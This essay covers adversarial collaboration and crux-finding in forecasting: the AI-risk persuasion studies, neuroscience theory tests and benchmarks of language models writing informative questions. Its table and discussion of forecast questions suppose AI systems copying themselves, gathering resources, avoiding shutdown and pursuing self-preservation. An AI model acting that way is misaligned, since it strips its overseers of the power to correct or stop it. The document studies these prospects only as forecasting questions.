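> On 31 December 2027, a person both sides trust will write 50 new scenes, each with five details that an ordinary illustrator could draw. The best public model gets one attempt at each. If it gets at least 45 right, Marcus will say publicly that image models can combine the parts of a scene. If it gets fewer than 30 right, Alexander will say publicly that they still can't. Anyone may propose a harder test afterwards, but it won't change this result.

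Developers can't train on scenes that nobody has written yet, and both men know in advance what they will have to admit. Barnett could have used a similar rule when he found out how easy the MATH problems were. A reader offered to replace them with something closer to what Barnett had thought they measured, but by then Barnett couldn't think of a good substitute.

Marcus complains about forecasters who move the date. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he said it would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars each time and got no reply. He also says most reporters repeated the new forecast without mentioning the old one.

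A scoring rule can prevent this too. Every forecast gets a probability and a date, the organiser scores it on that date, and a later date counts as a new forecast. Suppose Musk had given 80% both times and a doubter had given 20%. The failure in 2025 would have put the doubter two bits ahead. If Musk's second forecast came true, they would be level again. A doubter who said "not by 2025" also gets credit only for 2025, and needs a new forecast with a new probability to get credit for 2027.

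## Searching for disagreements with groups of forecasters and with language models

Marcus and Alexander would end their argument about image models sooner if they agreed beforehand what each would have to admit. Some scientists already do this through *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would count for each side, often with a neutral team in charge. Unlike forecasters, these scientists can run an experiment instead of waiting years for an outcome.

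### A test of two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain suddenly broadcasts it to many regions at once. This burst of activity, called ignition, involves the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network influence one another, and the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

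*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan for testing the workspace theory against integrated information theory. Its co-authors include Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of the first theory, and Giulio Tononi, who proposed the second. They planned to show people clearly visible pictures for different lengths of time. Both theories allow for a strong brain response when a picture appears, so later activity is more useful for telling them apart. The workspace theory predicted a second burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture vanished. Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible.

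*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025) reports the Cogitate Consortium's experiment on 256 people. The second burst and the lasting synchronisation were both mostly missing. The results also supported part of each theory. Some regions at the back of the brain kept responding for as long as the picture lasted, and frontal regions synchronised with early visual ones in a way that depended on what the picture showed.

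*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) describes how people received the results. The consortium declined to name a winner and treated the failed predictions as weakening the theories but not refuting them. Supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. They can't easily blame insensitive instruments for the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared.

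The result would be easier to interpret if the two sides had written down probabilities. Suppose each had given its own prediction a 90% chance and the rival prediction 30%. The missing burst would favour integrated information theory by 70 to 10, and the missing synchronisation would favour the workspace theory by the same amount, so the odds between them would not change overall. But a third theory that gave both predictions 30% would be ahead of each of them by 7 to 1.

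Requiring every theory to make a prediction also has a drawback. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from another adversarial collaboration, explains that researchers may have to compromise on an experiment that tests only a peripheral part of each theory. Some theories also need extra assumptions to predict anything about that experiment, so their supporters have little confidence in the prediction. Christiano and Yudkowsky accepted a similar compromise when they settled on the mathematical olympiad.

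Scientists seldom abandon their theories after such a study. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants whether they or their adversary had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify. One said that each theory had "evolved a bit". The consciousness researchers evidently still find the method worthwhile. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), again including Tononi, have published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

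### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The most thorough adversarial collaboration on AI grew out of a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had moved the other much. Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough.

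The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

They followed much the same steps as Yudkowsky and Christiano. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then suggested events by 2030 that might change someone's mind. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and wrote four other questions, more carefully, that took about an hour. People gave the probability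 of each event and the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened.

At the start, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.10% and the median worried participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

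Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two groups still disagreed. In a final survey, each group gave a fair account of the other's best arguments, although they didn't have to pass for members of the other group, as they would in Caplan's test. The sceptics did leave out the first argument on the worried group's own list, which was that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

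### Which questions ranked highest

The table shows six of the questions, with each group's median answers. The figures in a row may come from different people, so they aren't always exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried group | Chance: sceptics | Worried group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
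| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Researchers publish four demonstrations of AI pursuing goals such as self-preservation | 65% | 14% | 21% / 21% | 0.15% / 0.1% |
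| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

For both groups, the most informative question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The worried group would become much less worried if the five safety researchers did, and the sceptics would become more worried if other superforecasters did. (Christiano, one of the five researchers, was still very worried in November 2026.) These answers show whom each group trusts, but they don't identify the evidence that would matter, such as whatever would persuade superforecasters to raise their estimate to 5%.

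The first question in the table did the most to bring the groups together. The question is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will reach this conclusion by the end of 2030. One of two versions of this question reduced disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. The next best question did so for only seven pairs.

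The question is also an excellent contrastive prediction. If the testers reach that conclusion, the result will favour the worried group's forecast by 25 to 1; otherwise, it will favour the sceptics' by 1.3 to 1. On average, the question should provide 0.86 bits if the worried group's figure is right and 0.35 bits if the sceptics' is, compared with about 0.05 for the olympiad question. The worried group had given 40% when they answered a slightly different version in ten minutes, so wording or extra thought can change these numbers considerably.

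But the question settles much less about the risk of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic, Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a worried participant, Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If the testers found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so they would disagree more. If the testers didn't find them, Yael would go down to 19.4%, which would narrow the gap. Given their combined estimates of how likely each result is, the gap should shrink on average from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7, or by about 5% on the study's logarithmic scale.

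A positive finding would make some of the worried participants more worried, because dangerous AI would be closer, and others less worried, because it would show that testers were good enough to catch the problem by 2030. One sceptic pointed out that an AI might only barely have the three abilities, and that people would probably respond by improving their safeguards.

The likelier answer to the question about safety researchers, that they wouldn't change their minds, would widen the gap between the groups. In one typical pair, it would raise the worried participant's forecast from 30% to about 34%, while a change of mind would lower it to 15%. The sceptic would stay at practically zero either way, and thought there was only a 1% chance that the researchers would change their minds.

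### Why the questions explained so little

The median worried participant would learn only 5% as much from the answer to the question they found most informative as from finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The median sceptic would learn 10% as much.

Questions on several popular subjects were worth nothing to the median member of either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030. Many participants didn't think 4% growth would be especially surprising or had much to do with AI risk. Another was the question about four published demonstrations. Both groups thought it important whether capable AI will tend to protect itself and gather resources whatever its goals are, but the question's wording didn't capture this. Some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and one complained that every probability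 was "extremely sensitive to what counts".

People can also agree on the wording of an outcome but imagine different events. If the outcome is that an AI resists being shut down, someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a machine holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a minor incident that technically meets the terms. They are then judging different events when they say how much the outcome would change their minds.

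The biggest differences concerned the years after 2030. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI will cause some very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as halving the population. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450, so a question that ends in 2030 can't do much to settle this disagreement.

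Each group had only 11 people, so many of the rankings could be due to chance. Better questions may also exist, and Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to propose some.

### Interviewing experts to find better questions

In another project, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters one at a time. It asked them for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would clearly change their estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100. The researchers then wrote 75 questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates.

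The researchers compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular ones, the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public websites. Nine of the interview questions were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best interview question, about AI killing large numbers of people by 2050 without an effective response, scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

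The difference is large, but the popular questions were easy to beat, since people don't usually choose them for what they reveal about extinction. The eight judges were also all fairly sceptical superforecasters, so their ratings show what would change a sceptic's mind. They cared more about actual harm than about whether researchers had learned to make AI safe, which mattered more to the experts. A question can score well with these judges even if they and the worried experts would give the event the same probability.

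The interviews took a great deal of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews, and language models to write and sort the questions.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions from the 2023 study run until 2030, so nobody can yet say which group forecast better overall. The last question in the table may have been settled early. If AI's recent solutions to open mathematical problems satisfy its terms, the result favours the sceptics by 2 to 1, because they had thought this outcome more likely than the worried group did. Many people would have guessed the opposite. But neither group expected the answer to reveal much about the risk of catastrophe.

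An older forecast suggests the opposite. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the mathematical olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. An unsigned web page, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, mentions a September 2025 review that found both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress. According to the page, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve.

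*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study, raises the question of how far people should trust a group's estimate for 2100 if the group turns out to be right about 2030. In the comments, one reader suggested that the worried side needs longer arguments because it is predicting a break with history. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. This reader thought that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record, it probably isn't good enough.

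The sceptics' forecasting record supports their view less than it seems to. Most evidence about superforecasters comes from political questions that were settled within two years, and their error on the olympiad question was twice the experts'. But that question has so little to do with extinction that the experts' better forecast gives their own view little support.

In 2025 the institute and METR, the organisation in the 2023 question, ran a pilot study on a narrower subject, how AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a problem of wording. Forecasters need to know when two models perform equally well to measure how much more efficient AI development has become, but no single benchmark fairly compares a weak model with a much stronger one. The study's solution was an imagined panel of experts who judge each model's economic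 value. Economic value is closer to what people care about than a test score, but harder for a judge to look up.

### Asking language models for the questions

Interviews are expensive, so it would help if a language model could suggest the questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, the essay that introduced Arjun and Bernice, describes an early attempt, a very small contest at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the people in a room wrote questions that would help forecast something difficult, such as what share of married couples worldwide will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged these questions, along with some from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, by making forecasts with them. The essay reports that the judges, who didn't know which questions were which, found the model's more informative on average.

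Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *CruxBench*. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, leaving out sport, cryptocurrency and the weather. For each question, they gave a language model up to ten news articles and asked it to propose a yes-or-no question that would be resolved within a given 30-day period and would help predict the answer to the original. For example, someone who wants to know whether there will be a recession might ask whether investment in AI data centres will fall in the next six months.

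Another model then searched the news to find out whether and when the answer to the proposed question had become clear. The researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before then with the average in the 24 hours after. The question's score was the KL divergence between the two averages, in bits, so a question scored well if the market moved a lot when the answer came. A question without a clear answer scored zero.

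The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, which is what a question would score if the price moved from 50% to a little over 57%. Choosing a moment at random would score 0.007 bits, the same as a move from 50% to 55%, because prices are always changing. Choosing the best moment in hindsight would score 0.129 bits, the same as a move from 50% to 71%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random choice, but the other five models did not clearly beat it. These three results are less certain than they look because the researchers didn't adjust their tests for having tried eight models.

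The models had difficulty choosing events that mattered, but they rarely failed because of vague wording. Events clearly settled 95% of the questions from Claude Opus 4.6 and 94% of those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the eight models.

Small differences in wording could also determine a question's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, the market was on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1 generated one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The police arrested two men on 25 October and the price moved sharply, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. Prosecutors brought charges four days later, when the price had already moved, so the second question scored only 0.002 bits.

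Dai and colleagues found that three models forecast better when given Claude Opus 4.6's questions and the answers. The models' Brier score (the average squared error of their probabilities, where lower is better) fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Questions from GPT-5.4 helped less, even though they scored almost as well. Many were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without giving much evidence of what will eventually happen.

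CruxBench uses past events, so it can't fairly test the newest models, which may have read about those events in training. The price may also move because of other news on the same day. The researchers therefore report only a model's average and don't treat the score on any single question as reliable.

### Whether a model can foresee its own disagreements

A language model that forecasts the same event several times will often give different reasons. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict where these forecasts will disagree. The paper calls a factual question a "crux" if the forecasts take different sides on it and its answer might have changed the conclusion.

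Their main test used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament. They had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, forecast each game nine times. Before the tournament they had prepared three scouting reports on every team, and each forecast used one report per team. The researchers then looked for the cruxes in three ways:

- They gave the model all the reports and asked for facts on which "reasonable analysts would take opposing positions".
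- They asked it to find the cruxes in a single finished forecast.
- They had it compare the nine forecasts two at a time and find the facts on which each pair disagreed.

The third list contains the disagreements that actually occurred, so the researchers used it to judge the other two. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted a disagreement about whether free throws would be decisive. The forecasts instead differed on whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

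To compare the first and third lists, the researchers took up to 25 questions from each and grouped questions if answering one would also answer the other. On average, 13% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39% if the questions were shuffled between the lists at random. For 15 events from Metaculus, the figure was 40%, compared with 71% under random shuffling. The predicted disagreements matched the real ones less often than they would have by chance, so the two lists tended to be about different things.

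Asking for more specific questions didn't increase the overlap, and three other families of models had the same problem. Reading one finished forecast worked better than predicting, but still missed most of the disagreements about basketball. Comparing several forecasts has no easy substitute, although comparing five of the nine found 61% of the cruxes.

Reber and colleagues are cautious about the size of the effect. They mostly used small models, and the one that predicted the cruxes of the Metaculus forecasts had not seen the search results behind those forecasts. They also counted every crux equally, whether or not it would have changed the forecast much. Some of the basketball disagreements may have arisen only because one scouting report mentioned something another left out. Forecasters can look up a fact about an earlier game, so differing over it doesn't mean they disagree about how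 the world works.

### Arguing with a model

A language model can also argue the other side. In two experiments, 807 adults made 4,564 predictions, explained each one to a language model, and then gave a final prediction. The researchers had the model either support or criticise the person's reasoning. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions* reports that when people's first predictions were wrong, those who talked to the critical model more often moved towards what happened, and ended up more accurate, than those who talked to the supportive one. For the second experiment, the researchers registered their plan in advance and gave participants an incentive to be accurate.

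But talking to a model made people less accurate when their first prediction had been good. Nobody knows in advance which of their predictions are good, so the overall benefit depends on how often people start out wrong. Arguing with a model would make sense for the forecasts one is least sure of.

The researchers had instructed the critical model to criticise people's predictions, and it would have criticised the opposite predictions just as readily, so its criticism didn't come from expecting or doubting any outcome. Someone could become a better forecaster this way without learning where they disagree with any other person.

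### Whether a generated question separates two people

None of these experiments with language models tested whether a model can find an outcome on which two particular people differ. CruxBench comes closest to measuring whether a question is informative, but a market price combines everyone's opinion. Suppose news moves half the traders from 50% to 70% and the other half from 50% to 30%. The price might not move, and the question would score zero even though it had revealed a sharp disagreement. If the news instead moved everyone from 50% to 70%, the question would score well without revealing any disagreement.

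The basketball study looks for disagreements only between forecasts by copies of the same model. The nine copies share the same training, so they may all take for granted something that Mira and Tom dispute. The study's clearest lesson for people is that comparing finished forecasts works better than guessing where they will differ. Yudkowsky found the same when he guessed at Christiano's views on programmers' pay.

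Of these studies, only the 2023 study of AI risk measured differences between real people on both the event and the larger question. Its participants only predicted how much they would change their minds, and most of those predictions can't be checked before 2030.

Testing language models directly would not be difficult. Researchers could recruit pairs of people who disagree, ask each pair to write ten outcomes they expect to disagree about, and ask a model for ten more based on both people's accounts of their views. Both people would then give probabilities for all twenty, without knowing which ones the model wrote, and say how each outcome would change their view of the larger question. The model would be useful if its outcomes produced wider gaps in probability than the pair's own and also mattered to the larger question. The question about AI copying itself, where the forecasts were 25%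 and 1%, would be a good standard to beat.
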